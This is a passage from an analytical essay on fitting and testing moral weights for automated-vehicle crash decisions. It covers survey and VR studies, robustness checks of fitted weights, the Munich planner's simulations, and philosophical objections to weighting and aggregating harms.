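The preference for killing the careless person rests on a difference of 0.74. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.4 in that difference, if the estimates for blame and injury are independent. The true difference could therefore be close to zero or even have the opposite sign, but a vehicle running the function would still act on 0.74.

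Some of the other coefficients have a strange order. A minor infraction counts as worse than speeding through a residential area, and harming a 30-year-old counts as worse than harming a child. The age result is probably noise, since the difference of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.39.

The coefficients are harder to interpret because many of their estimates are strongly correlated. In the critical model, 13 pairs correlate above 0.8 in absolute value, and in the non-critical model 30 pairs do. The estimates for severe trauma and full responsibility, for example, have a correlation of 0.87. Such correlations arise when the scenarios don't vary two attributes independently enough for the fit to separate their effects. Gros and colleagues first take these correlations as evidence that participants link the two ideas morally, but later treat them as a statistical problem, which is the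 better reading.

Only 12 of the 30 scenarios were critical, so the fit had 12 different comparisons between critical actions. The second stage has 14 gaps to estimate: three for each of the four attributes with four levels, and one each for physical and psychological harm, which had only two levels in these scenarios. Twelve comparisons can't determine 14 unknowns, however many people answer, so more scenarios would have helped more than more students. The remaining information has to come from participants who rejected both actions, and such answers made up only 3.4 per cent of the total.

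To reduce the problem, the team dropped or merged the coefficients that were hardest to separate, which left about 14 parameters in each model. The simplified models correctly predicted an average of 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions over five rounds of testing on held-back data, with a range of 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent. The coefficients in the table come from the full models, so these results don't validate them.

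Each round of testing used 417 or 418 answers, which suggests that the team split the data by answer rather than by scenario. If so, the models were predicting new answers to scenarios already in their training data, and they might be less accurate on an unfamiliar crash.

The coefficient for blamelessness is −1.89 in the model of critical cases and −0.72 in the model of non-critical ones. Gros and colleagues take this as a sign that blame matters more when lives are at stake, but each logit fit has its own scale, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

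Participants also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29, so any single set of weights will mispredict many people's choices. Gros and colleagues regard this as genuine moral disagreement and suggest fitting weights that vary between people, or separate functions for groups with similar views. Gros's dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the following month, develops the same general approach.

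### Values of life from virtual driving

Earlier researchers fitted much simpler models and got much higher accuracy. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear a virtual-reality headset and drive a car along a suburban road. Obstacles emerged from fog, usually one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The car could not brake, so the driver had to choose a lane. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Drivers had four seconds to decide in one condition and one second in the other, with nine trials in each.

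The team pooled 909 choices per condition and fitted three logistic models of the "value of life".

| What gets its own number | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Each category of obstacle | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A model with one value per category predicted people's choices about as well as a model with one value per obstacle. The categories were empty lanes, objects, animals, humans, and groups of humans and animals. This is limited support for class weights, because most of the accuracy probably comes from easy choices, such as hitting an object instead of a person. When both obstacles are single humans, the category model values them equally and can only predict from driving habits, such as staying in the starting lane. The experiment therefore provides little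 evidence about how people weigh a pedestrian against a passenger, since both belong to the human category.

The obstacle model assigns a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which predicts that 65.5 per cent of drivers would save the boy. The model's predictions depend only on differences between values, so the ratio of these two does not show that a boy counts 1.3 times as much as a man. Adding 10 to every obstacle's value would leave all the predictions unchanged but shrink the ratio to 1.05. To get a valence weight, the analyst would first have to set the value of an empty lane to zero.

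Time pressure caused more mistakes. In trials with an empty lane, drivers hit the only obstacle on the road 12.0 per cent of the time when they had one second to decide, compared with 2.8 per cent when they had four. The spread of the fitted values also halved. Random mistakes shrink all the coefficients in a logit model together, so the narrower spread doesn't show that hurried people value lives more equally. Sütfeld and colleagues accept that the extra mistakes might explain all of the narrowing.

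Keeling (2017), in a commentary also titled *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, raised two objections to programming cars according to such judgments. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response* that the study was a test of whether the method and the models are feasible.

A 2008 survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson comes closer to measuring a weight for a class of road user. They asked people which of two road-safety measures they would fund, and found that respondents valued pedestrians' lives above those of car drivers of the same age.

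Bergmann and colleagues ran related virtual-reality experiments with 189 people. They reported shares of choices instead of fitted weights, but one series allows a rough inference about weights. On a mountain road, drivers had to either hit a group of two to seven people or steer into a chasm. A driver who values her own life at 3.5 times another person's should hit a group of three but sacrifice herself for a group of four.

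| Behaviour | Share of participants | Implied weight for own life |
|---|---|---|
| Always chose the chasm | 39% | Below 2 |
| Switched as the group grew | 17% | Between 2 and 7 |
| Always hit the group | 20% | Above 7 |
| No consistent pattern | 24% | None fits every answer |

Most participants chose the chasm at every group size, from 52 per cent for two people to about 70 per cent for five or more. A weight fitted to the majority answers would therefore be below 2 and would not reflect the fifth of participants who never sacrificed themselves.

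The same study shows how beliefs about injury can affect a weight. Drivers who had to hit either a kneeling or a standing man spared the kneeling one 62 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen the kneeling posture because a lower head seemed more vulnerable. A model that gave each man a value without recording his risk of injury would give the kneeling man extra moral priority because of that vulnerability.

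### Models fitted to the Moral Machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine survey. They described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of people of each type, whether they were passengers and whether they were crossing legally. They fitted a separate set of weights to each person's answers, then averaged these into a single set for choosing between outcomes quickly.

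The paper's reported accuracy of 98.2 per cent is how often the averaged weights pick the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models, not how often either one predicts what a real person chose. The individual models are probably weak, because each person made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with ten features instead of 23, the method needed 30 comparisons per person to reach 84.3 per cent.

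Noothigattu and colleagues also warn against reading preferences as values. If people prefer saving a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much, because nearly everyone might agree on a small difference in worth.

Averaging can also let a majority override a minority. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses two groups that know a system will average their weights. Members can gain by misreporting their preferences, and whenever the groups settle into a stable pattern of reporting (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority gets its way in every case.

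When each person gives only a few answers, a model of one person's choices can also draw on other people's answers. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assumed that each person's weights vary around a group average. They also replaced separate weights for the survey's 20 characters with weights for shared features such as "old" or "doctor". They fitted the model to eight answers per person and tested it on five more. It predicted those answers more accurately than three simpler models did, although the paper shows the accuracies only on a graph. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) likewise combines people's answers, using models of whole countries because models of individuals are too inaccurate.

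*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) provides the clearest measurement of how well one number per class can fit human choices. They fitted a series of models to 15.2 million dilemmas in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
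| One weight per type of character | 71.9% |
| Character weights and both penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, with group contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly the best any model could do, since no model can predict both sides of a split vote. A model with one weight per character achieves most of that performance. Because everyone hit in these dilemmas dies, the weights express priority separately from the severity of the harm, as a valence should. But they cover only comparisons between pedestrians, and they depend on features such as age and sex, which European law excludes from consideration when lives are at risk.

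### Where one number per class falls short

Adding the two penalties improved accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, closing much of the gap between character weights and the ceiling. Interactions and other refinements added only 1.2 points more on average, but leaving them out can still cause large errors in particular cases.

In the survey, people largely excused a child who crossed illegally alone, but were harder on her side when an adult was with her. A model can't capture this interaction if it gives each character a fixed weight and each side one penalty for crossing illegally. Suppose the choice is between a girl crossing illegally and an old woman crossing legally. Adding the same adult to each side changed people's choices, but it wouldn't change the model's prediction because the two adults cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on new participants and found the effect in three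 of the four versions where they expected it.

Several of the Dutch students similarly said that blame mattered less when the victim was a child. Gros and colleagues did not analyse interactions, so their function subtracts the same amount for blamelessness at every age. A weighted sum can reproduce the effect if careless adults count for less than lawful adults while children keep the same weight whether careless or lawful. However, this requires more classes, one of which depends on age.

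Research since 2025 has questioned simple sums more generally. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on who should receive a donated kidney, found linear models hard to justify for moral decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) proposes two-stage models that try to follow how people reach decisions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Moral Machine survey's estimates of nine human preferences to evaluate language models. A model that matches these estimates well also reproduces the effects of the survey's two-option format.

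### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these fits assume that a person would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this using choices between kidney patients instead of road users. In two studies, 30 and 82 participants chose between pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six of the pairs repeated across sessions. People departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time in controversial cases, and at most 1 per cent of the time in the second study's uncontroversial cases. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions also made significantly different predictions.

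The evidence of consistency from the Dutch experiment is weaker. Participants switched between the first and second action on 56 per cent of consecutive choices. Gros and colleagues take this as a sign of thoughtful engagement, but someone choosing at random would also switch about half the time. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

Unstable answers are a particular problem for calibration because people find the two actions almost equally bad in the most useful scenarios, where the preferred action switches near the weight in doubt. Designers should therefore repeat the scenarios closest to the switching point on different days. If a person's answers keep changing, recording that she accepts either action is safer than letting her latest answer set a limit on the weight.

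## Testing the weights before use

Weights that produce every desired outcome in the benchmark scenarios can still fail in a scenario outside the benchmark, at a slightly different speed, or when better injury data become available. Five tests can reveal such failures before the weights are used in a vehicle. The first four need only harm figures and a short program, so it makes sense to run them before the fifth, which needs a driving simulator.

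| Test | What failure looks like | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios kept out of the fit | The car takes an action that the people setting the weights reject | The benchmark set, or the classes and the rule if no weight passes |
| Small changes of speed and position | The action changes although nothing of moral importance has | The scenarios that set the range, and any severity limit |
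| Errors in harm estimates | A plausible error pushes the weight out of the range | The harm model, and the choice of weight inside the range |
| Other decision rules | Another rule, with its own fitted weights, does better on the scenarios kept out | The decision rule |
| Large samples of simulated traffic | One class suffers more than anyone intended, or the car brakes and swerves for nobody's benefit | The ordinary-driving weight and the other driving parameters |

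### Scenarios kept out of the fit

Before fitting the weights, the designers set aside some scenarios, along with their desired outcomes, for testing. All versions of a scene have to stay in the same set. If the designers fit the weights to the barrier scene with one and three passengers, then test them on the version with two, the test almost repeats the fit. The accuracy test of the Dutch goal function probably had this weakness.

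The pedestrian weight of 1.68 had the largest margin in the range from 0.92 to 4. It would fail if the designers had held back the simulation with two pedestrians and an oncoming car and wanted the automated vehicle to spare the pedestrian. Weights between 2.39 and 4 would pass, so the classes and the rule would be fine, and the benchmark set would have been too small to locate the weight. If another held-back scenario required a weight below 2, no weight would pass both, and the designers would have to look for a missing distinction, such as right of way, or a different rule. Designers can't retest the weights on a scenario they used to repair them, so they should leave some scenarios unused until the end.

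It also helps to know how easily the formula fits random answers. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 247 people nine questions about how to share out risk between two persons, then fitted three weights to each person's answers. Some set of weights matched all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants. Random answers would have matched about 7 per cent of the time, so the formula captures something about how these people judged. But all nine questions were used in the fit, so the result doesn't show that the weights would predict their answers to new questions.

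### Small changes of speed and position

The next test changes each scenario slightly, for example by having the pedestrian step out half a metre closer or the car arrive 1 metre per second faster. Some change of action is unavoidable near a switching point, but the designers need to check that the action changes only once, at a speed they can accept, and doesn't switch back and forth. They should also test the moments just before and after the one they specified, since Hajieghrary and colleagues found that suitable weights can stop working within a fraction of a second.

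The narrow range of 0.83 to 0.92 for the pedestrian's weight, from the street scene with the other car, the pedestrian and the wall, does badly here because it assumes that the car has a 10 per cent chance of drifting onto each neighbouring path. If better steering halves that chance, the switching point becomes 0.969 at 15 metres per second and 0.975 at 7.5. Hitting the pedestrian at the higher speed then requires a weight below 0.969, and hitting the wall at the lower speed requires one above 0.975, so no weight satisfies both. This happens whenever the chance of drifting each way is below about 5.4 per cent. A car with a weight of 0.87 and the improved steering would hit the pedestrian at both speeds.

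Nobody's moral view changed between the two versions, so the scenarios are at fault. The designers should replace them with conflicts that depend less on the steering model.

### A 10 per cent error in one harm figure

The same range shows how much depends on the injury estimates. Suppose that the wall crash is 10 per cent worse for the passengers than Evans and colleagues assumed. Their harm rises from 15.80 to 17.38 at 15 metres per second and from 6.07 to 6.68 at 7.5. This also makes heading for the pedestrian slightly worse for them, because the car may drift into the wall. With *p* as the pedestrian's weight and everyone in a car weighted at 1, the totals are:

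| Initial speed | Heading for the pedestrian | Heading for the wall | Old switching point | New switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 4.30 + 12.57*p* | 15.64 + 1.57*p* | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 7.5 m/s | 2.26 + 4.50*p* | 6.01 + 0.56*p* | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The feasible range moves to between 0.95 and 1.03, which excludes every value in the old range. With the old midpoint of 0.87, the car would now hit the pedestrian at the lower speed, when the desired outcome is to hit the wall. That weight stops working once the estimate is about 3.5 per cent too low or 4 per cent too high. An error of 7 per cent in one direction or 8 per cent in the other rules out the entire old range. The shift also matters legally, because the old range lay wholly below the European minimum of 1 and the new one extends above it.

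In the harm formula, a modest error of 10 per cent means that the passengers' probability of serious injury in the wall crash is 18 per cent instead of 10 at the higher speed, and 9 per cent instead of zero at the lower.

Only relative errors in the harm figures affect the range. It stays the same if every figure is 10 per cent too low, but falls to between 0.75 and 0.83 if only the pedestrian's is. A thorough test would therefore draw many random combinations of errors and count how often each candidate weight still gives all the desired outcomes. Errors with a common cause, such as a wrong estimate of the car's mass, should vary together in each draw.

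The wider range of 0.92 to 4, which came from the two wall outcomes and the parked lorry, leaves much more room for error. If crashes into the wall and the lorry are both 10 per cent worse for the passengers, the range becomes 1.03 to 4.4, and the weight of 1.68 is still well inside it. A weight of 1, which someone might choose because it is closest to equality, fails once the error exceeds about 7 per cent. When a weight fails this test, the designers can move it further from the edge of the range, look for better injury data, or accept that the scenarios can't be used to determine the weight.

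### How well injury can be predicted

Geisslinger's planner uses a more developed injury model than the linear scale behind the street scene. It first calculates each person's change of velocity from both vehicles' masses, their speeds and the angle between them. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts this into a probability of MAIS3+ injury:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × change of velocity − *c*area))

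The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ differ between people inside a vehicle and people outside one, and *c*area depends on which side of the vehicle takes the impact. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and the harm from many bruises no longer adds up as easily to the harm from one broken spine.

The model has known faults. It predicts a little harm even when the velocity doesn't change. In the records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than crashes on the passenger's side, mainly because the driver's seat is more likely to be occupied, so Geisslinger made the two sides equal. The calculation also has to be quick, because the planner repeats it for many possible paths ten times a second.

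*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* instead estimates the risk to people inside the car from how far its front would crumple against a barrier. It treats the front as a spring, with a stiffness fitted to a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. Up to 0.59 metres, the designed crumple zone absorbs the crash and the method counts the risk as low. For pedestrians, it uses impact speed. Because crumpling distance and speed have different units, the method converts both into a "utility cost". That conversion determines how bad a pedestrian's injury is compared with a passenger's, so it can partly act as a valence weight even though it isn't labelled as one.

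The pedestrian data are thin too. One British study in that paper, covering 108 collisions, found that about a third of severe injuries happened below 30 km/h, and an American study reported nearly the same share below 32 km/h. The harm formula needs the probability that a person hit at 30 km/h will be severely hurt, but these figures only show how severe injuries are distributed across speeds. The paper also cites earlier work on motorway crashes in which changing a vehicle's mass was enough to change the lane the car selected.

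Switching the street scene to Geisslinger's model would make the old weights useless. On his scale, harm is the probability of serious injury. The street scene's published figures imply a probability of zero for the wall crash at 7.5 metres per second, so the passengers' harm in that crash would drop from 6.07 to zero.

### Trying other decision rules

A weight means something different under each rule, so the same number can acceptably lead to different actions. To compare the rules fairly, designers fit the weights separately under each one, then test them on scenarios left out of the fitting. If the weighted sum gets six of ten of these scenarios right and a rule with a severity limit gets nine, the designers should reconsider their choice of rule before adjusting the weights further.

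Scenarios in which the rules disagree are also the best ones to show people. Geisslinger compared where the car would be two seconds ahead if it followed each of three risk-distribution principles on its own. The positions were usually close together, but in some scenarios were more than 10 metres apart. He suggests building a library of ethical test cases from scenarios like these, including ones where a car programmed to be purely selfish would act differently. He admits that setting the pass mark is harder, because the law sets rules for how the algorithm must treat people but none for how to test it.

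### The Munich planner in 2,000 scenarios

The best model for a large-scale test is the planner that Maximilian Geisslinger and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. At each step the software generates many possible paths. For each path it multiplies every road user's probability of collision by the estimated harm. It discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, provided that others remain, and picks the path with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If no acceptable path remains, only risk counts. The risk cost is

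*w*B × average risk + *w*E × average difference between people's risks + *w*M × greatest possible harm − *w*B × reduction for responsibility

The planner's weights apply to the principles of low total risk, equality, and protecting whoever could be hurt worst, not to pedestrians or passengers as such. The harm model accounts for a pedestrian's fragility. The planner raises the greatest possible harm to a power to bring it to a similar scale as the other terms.

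The responsibility term comes closest to a valence. It discounts the risk of people who break traffic rules, and gives every motorised road user a small discount based on mass, regardless of behaviour. As printed, the formula averages the risks in the first term but not the reductions in the last. With five road users and a responsibility of 0.3, a person's risk would have a weight of 1/5 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the formula would treat it as a benefit. The article says the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk for its own sake, so this is probably a notation error, but a test should check for it. The published simulations couldn't do so because they left responsibility out. The researchers omitted it because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

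The 2,000 scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. Many are deliberately dangerous, so the crash totals are a poor guide to crash rates on real roads. The 2023 article gave all the principles equal weight. In his dissertation, Geisslinger used average weights from the survey: 0.53 for low total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest harm. The participants were mostly German men in their twenties. He calls the average a compromise, since nobody asked them whether they could accept it.

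The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes in the dissertation. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimises, besides driving costs | Automated car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
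| Its own risk only | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three principles, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Minimising the greatest possible harm did almost as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it accepts likely crashes to avoid very unlikely disasters. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56 per cent. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from them to the automated car. By these figures, though, harm in the automated car rose by 0.51 and harm in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much. A test that measured harm only to passengers and pedestrians would not have shown the increase in other vehicles.

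The totals are small enough that a few crashes could change them, and they are reported without margins of error. The 2023 article, which used equal weights, found similar crash harm outside the car under the ethical and selfish planners, and attributed this to the small number of accidents and inaccurate risk estimates. The automated car's figure also includes crashes into fixed objects, a type of crash the other vehicles could not have.

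*Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a companion article, reports that lower limits on acceptable risk can reduce risk. In the dissertation, total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 when the limit was ten times stricter. Slowing down or stopping is dangerous when the simulated car behind follows a fixed path and does not brake. The strictest limit might do better in real traffic, so a test of cautious weights needs simulated drivers who react.

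In 2026 Tolksdorf and colleagues criticised the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the automated car's point of view. They object that it ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt and how well each can predict the other. The complaint about prediction is fair, because a car overtaking through someone's blind spot may be following a planned path that the other driver cannot predict. The complaint about injury seems overstated, since the Munich model calculates harm for each side from the masses and treats unprotected people separately.

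Designers could test a pedestrian weight at this scale by multiplying each pedestrian's risk by it in the average-risk term and running every scenario twice, once with the weight and once with every road user's weight set to 1. The difference in harm to each class would show which road users are harmed more when pedestrians get extra protection.

### Passing in dilemmas and failing on the road

Weights that pass every test on crash dilemmas can still make a car very unpleasant to ride in or drive behind. Weights of 1 for passengers and 1.68 for pedestrians give the same choices in dilemmas as weights of 10 and 16.8, because only the ratio matters there. Suppose an engineer copies the pedestrian weight into the score for ordinary driving, where its size also matters, and the car then passes someone standing on the pavement. The points and penalties below are invented, and each score is the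 progress points minus the weight times the closeness penalty.

| Action | Progress | Closeness penalty | Score, weight 1.68 | Score, weight 16.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | 5 | 0.3 | 4.50 | −0.04 |
| Swing into the opposite lane | 4 | 0.05 | 3.92 | 3.16 |
| Slow down in lane | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.33 | 0.82 |

With a pedestrian weight of 1.68, the car drives past people on the pavement, but with 16.8 it swings out around each of them, or brakes if the opposite lane is occupied. These manoeuvres put others at risk even though the pedestrians are in hardly any danger. This problem doesn't show up in crash scenarios, so the traffic sample has to include long stretches of uneventful driving, and the designers should count hard braking, lane departures and lost time as well as injuries.

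In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, counting only other people's risk sometimes reduced a car's progress. At T-junctions, when other road users found the car hard to predict, it covered an average of 46.4 metres if it counted only their risk, 52.3 metres if it counted only its own, and 52.0 metres if it counted both equally. But when vehicles merged and the others could predict the car well, it travelled further if it counted only their risk than if it counted only its own (99.7 metres against 92.6), and it came closer to other vehicles. Testing on only one type of road would have given the wrong idea of how the weights affect driving.

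### Fitting the driving parameters without undoing the weights

In the 2023 proposal, the designers fit the ethical weights before the other driving parameters. Evans and colleagues add that machine learning could estimate the others from recorded driving, "in iteration with" the ethical ones, so that the ethical constraints still hold.

The earlier cyclist example shows what can go wrong if the weights aren't tested. Passing close scored 5 − *w*, passing wide 4 − 0.2*w* and staying behind 1, where *w* is the cyclist's weight. With a weight of 2, the car passes wide. Now suppose the recorded drivers were in a hurry, and the fit doubles the value of progress. The scores become 10 − 2 = 8 for passing close, 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 for passing wide and 2 for staying behind. The car now passes close, although the cyclist's weight is still 2.

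If the value of progress is multiplied by *k*, the car passes wide only when the ethical weight *w* is between 1.25*k* and 15*k*. The designers can therefore keep the weight at 2 and prevent the learning program from raising *k* above 1.6, or let *k* reach 2 and raise the weight above 2.5. To alternate, they fix the ethical weight while fitting the driving parameters, check the everyday scenarios again, adjust the weight if any scenario fails, and repeat until neither the weight nor the parameters change. Comfort settings belong in the same loop, because a large penalty for braking can stop the car from slowing down for anyone.

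Under the proposal, the alternation between the two fits may never settle. If drivers in the data nearly always pass close, the two fits will keep conflicting. It is safer to give the learning program the desired outcomes as constraints, so that it can imitate human drivers only where they treat cyclists acceptably. If it then finds no usable parameters, the designers must reconsider the desired outcomes or the form of the driving score.

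The Munich simulations didn't test this interaction. Geisslinger set the weights for risk, speed and position in the lane by hand, kept them fixed and left comfort out. One of his examples still shows the problem. A car follows a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic, and the further its speed drops below the target, the more risk it accepts to overtake. It pulls out if there is no risk limit but stays behind with a limit of one in ten million, because a gain in progress can't make up for exceeding the limit while a safer path exists. The limit worked only when the planner looked two seconds ahead. When it looked one second ahead, the car could start overtaking before it had detected the danger.

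## Whether calibrated weights can be justified

Suppose someone asks why a car steered its two passengers into a barrier to spare a pedestrian. The engineer answers that pedestrians have a weight of 2.6. Asked why 2.6, she says that it makes cars steer in situations like this one, as a panel wanted. Her explanation is circular. The weight can't show that the panel was right, because a panel that wanted cars to spare men before women could have got its weights in the same way.

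Testing the weights on new scenarios doesn't make their justification less circular. If the panel members share a consistent prejudice, weights fitted to half of their answers will predict the other half well. Accurate predictions are evidence that the weights capture the panel's views, but not that those views are good.

### Cases and principles that correct each other

Moral philosophers have the same problem when they test principles against their own judgments about cases. Many use reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls first outlined in 1951. A person starts with judgments she is confident about and principles that seem to explain them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until everything fits together. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) explain in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel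 technologies* that the resulting views are justified because many considerations support one another.

Plain calibration adjusts the weights to fit the desired outcomes but never adjusts the outcomes. It can be defended by appeal to reflective equilibrium only if it also revises the desired outcomes in light of the weights.

For example, suppose a panel wants the car to spare a pedestrian a harm of 5 even though this causes its one passenger a harm of 30. The pedestrian's weight then has to be above 6. With such a weight, the car would also cause a passenger a harm of 60 to spare a pedestrian a harm of 10. In the harm formula, a harm of 10 could be a pedestrian hit at 8 metres per second, with a 20 per cent chance of serious injury. A harm of 60 could be a passenger whose velocity changes by 20 metres per second, with a two-in-three chance of serious injury. If the panel finds that trade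 indefensible, it should reconsider the answer that led to it. The members may discover that the picture showed a child, and that they would have answered differently about an adult. They would then have corrected their judgement about a case in the light of a principle, and the weight would no longer have to be above 6.

Sometimes a panel should change the principle instead. A panel that starts with equal weights might consider a pedestrian who has a green light at a marked crossing. The car can spare her a harm of 10 by causing its passenger a harm of 12, so with equal weights it hits her. If the members still can't accept this after careful thought, they have a reason to look for another principle, perhaps that people who benefit from a risky journey should bear more of its risk. They must then apply that principle to cases they hadn't considered, such as a child passenger who had no say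 in the trip.

A panel can also abuse revision by changing its answers until it is comfortable with the weights, which leaves the justification circular. Members should therefore write down the reasons for their answers before they see any weights, keep their original answers, and record why they made each change.

Peter Singer has a deeper objection to the method. He thinks many moral intuitions come from discarded religions and from customs that once helped groups survive, so making them coherent would not make them true. Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories also rest on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers. That seems right, but two careful panels with different starting points could still settle on pedestrian weights of 1.3 and 3 without either making a mistake. Reflective equilibrium can at most show that a weight is defensible, and several different weights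 may be defensible.

### Equal moral worth

A pedestrian weight of 2 applies to a position in traffic, and most people are pedestrians at some times and passengers at others. Someone who walks to the station in the morning and takes an automated taxi home in the evening has the higher weight on the first trip and the lower one on the second. This is the best reply to the objection that the weight treats passengers as worth half as much as pedestrians. The reply is much weaker for weights based on age or sex. It is imperfect even for road-user type, because a blind person who depends on automated taxis will spend more time with the lower weight than someone who walks to work.

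A weight with a neutral label can still be unfair. In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but the pattern is still discriminatory. Designers therefore have to look at who gets hurt when vehicles use the weights.

Equal weights can fail that test too. Hölzer points out that children may be at a disadvantage because sensors detect small objects less easily. Suppose the software multiplies the harm to each pedestrian by the detection confidence for that pedestrian. If the confidence is 0.9 for an adult and 0.6 for a child, equal weights of 1 become effective weights of 0.9 and 0.6.

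The more serious difficulty for unequal weights is that they can increase total expected harm. Savulescu and colleagues describe a simplified version of Rawls's social contract in which people choose a rule without knowing whether they will be passengers or pedestrians. In the barrier scenario with two passengers, the total expected harm is 9 if the car stays in its lane and 19 if it steers. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people would face an expected harm of 3 if the car stays and 6.3 if it steers. A pedestrian weight above 2.25 makes the car steer, which more than doubles that person's expected harm.

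This holds generally, because equal weights always select the action with the smallest total harm. When unequal weights change the choice, total harm according to the harm figures stays the same or goes up. Anyone who proposes unequal weights therefore needs a reason to accept more injury overall. Rawls himself would have had people look at the worst position instead of relying on equal chances, and in the barrier scenario that position is equally bad whichever action the car takes.

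### Adding up harms to different people

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's losses at all. In a 1977 article, John Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He argued that nobody suffers the sum of five deaths, so five deaths are not a worse loss for anyone than one death is. He would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of survival.

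Few people agree with Taurek. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only 2 of 109 participants would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. A car that tossed a coin would therefore be politically hopeless, but using the survey result to refute Taurek would make the argument circular again.

T. M. Scanlon's version of the objection is harder to dismiss. In his theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can reject a principle only for its effects on individuals. He imagines a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once means interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as the technician's pain.

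A weighted sum can't reproduce this judgment. Suppose an automated bus can spare a pedestrian a harm of 20 by braking hard, which would bruise each of its 50 standing passengers, a harm of 1 each. With a pedestrian weight of 2, the totals are 40 for hitting her and 50 for braking, so the bus hits her. A weight of 3 raises the first total to 60 and saves her, but the bus would still hit her if it had 61 standing passengers, and for any higher weight there is also some number of bruised passengers that would outweigh her injury.

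The Ethical Valence Theory originally included Scanlon's restriction to effects on single people, which Evans and colleagues adopted in 2020 because it would "prevent the aggregation of claims". Their 2023 chapter still draws on Scanlon, but one of its three decision rules, the weighted sum, aggregates claims, and they don't explain the change.

The earlier ban on adding up harms was never very strict. A 2020 conference paper by the same team added up unweighted harms, and the 2020 article's ranking of groups counted how many high-ranking people each vehicle carried. The 2023 chapter also allows decision rules to borrow from moral theories without following them exactly. That makes the theory flexible, but a designer who chooses the weighted sum can't defend it with contractualist arguments against adding up claims. The rule that minimises the largest weighted harm fits those arguments much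 better.

Alex Voorhoeve, whose 2014 article on competing claims both works cite, proposes a compromise that adds up claims only if each is strong enough to compete with the strongest one. Suppose a harm has to be at least a quarter of the largest harm to count. On the bus, the threshold is 5, so the bruises don't count and the bus brakes. If braking would instead cause three passengers a harm of 15 each, their total of 45 would count and outweigh the pedestrian's 40 at a weight of 2. But the compromise adds another number to calibrate, and it would ignore a harm of 4.9 while counting a harm of 5 in full.

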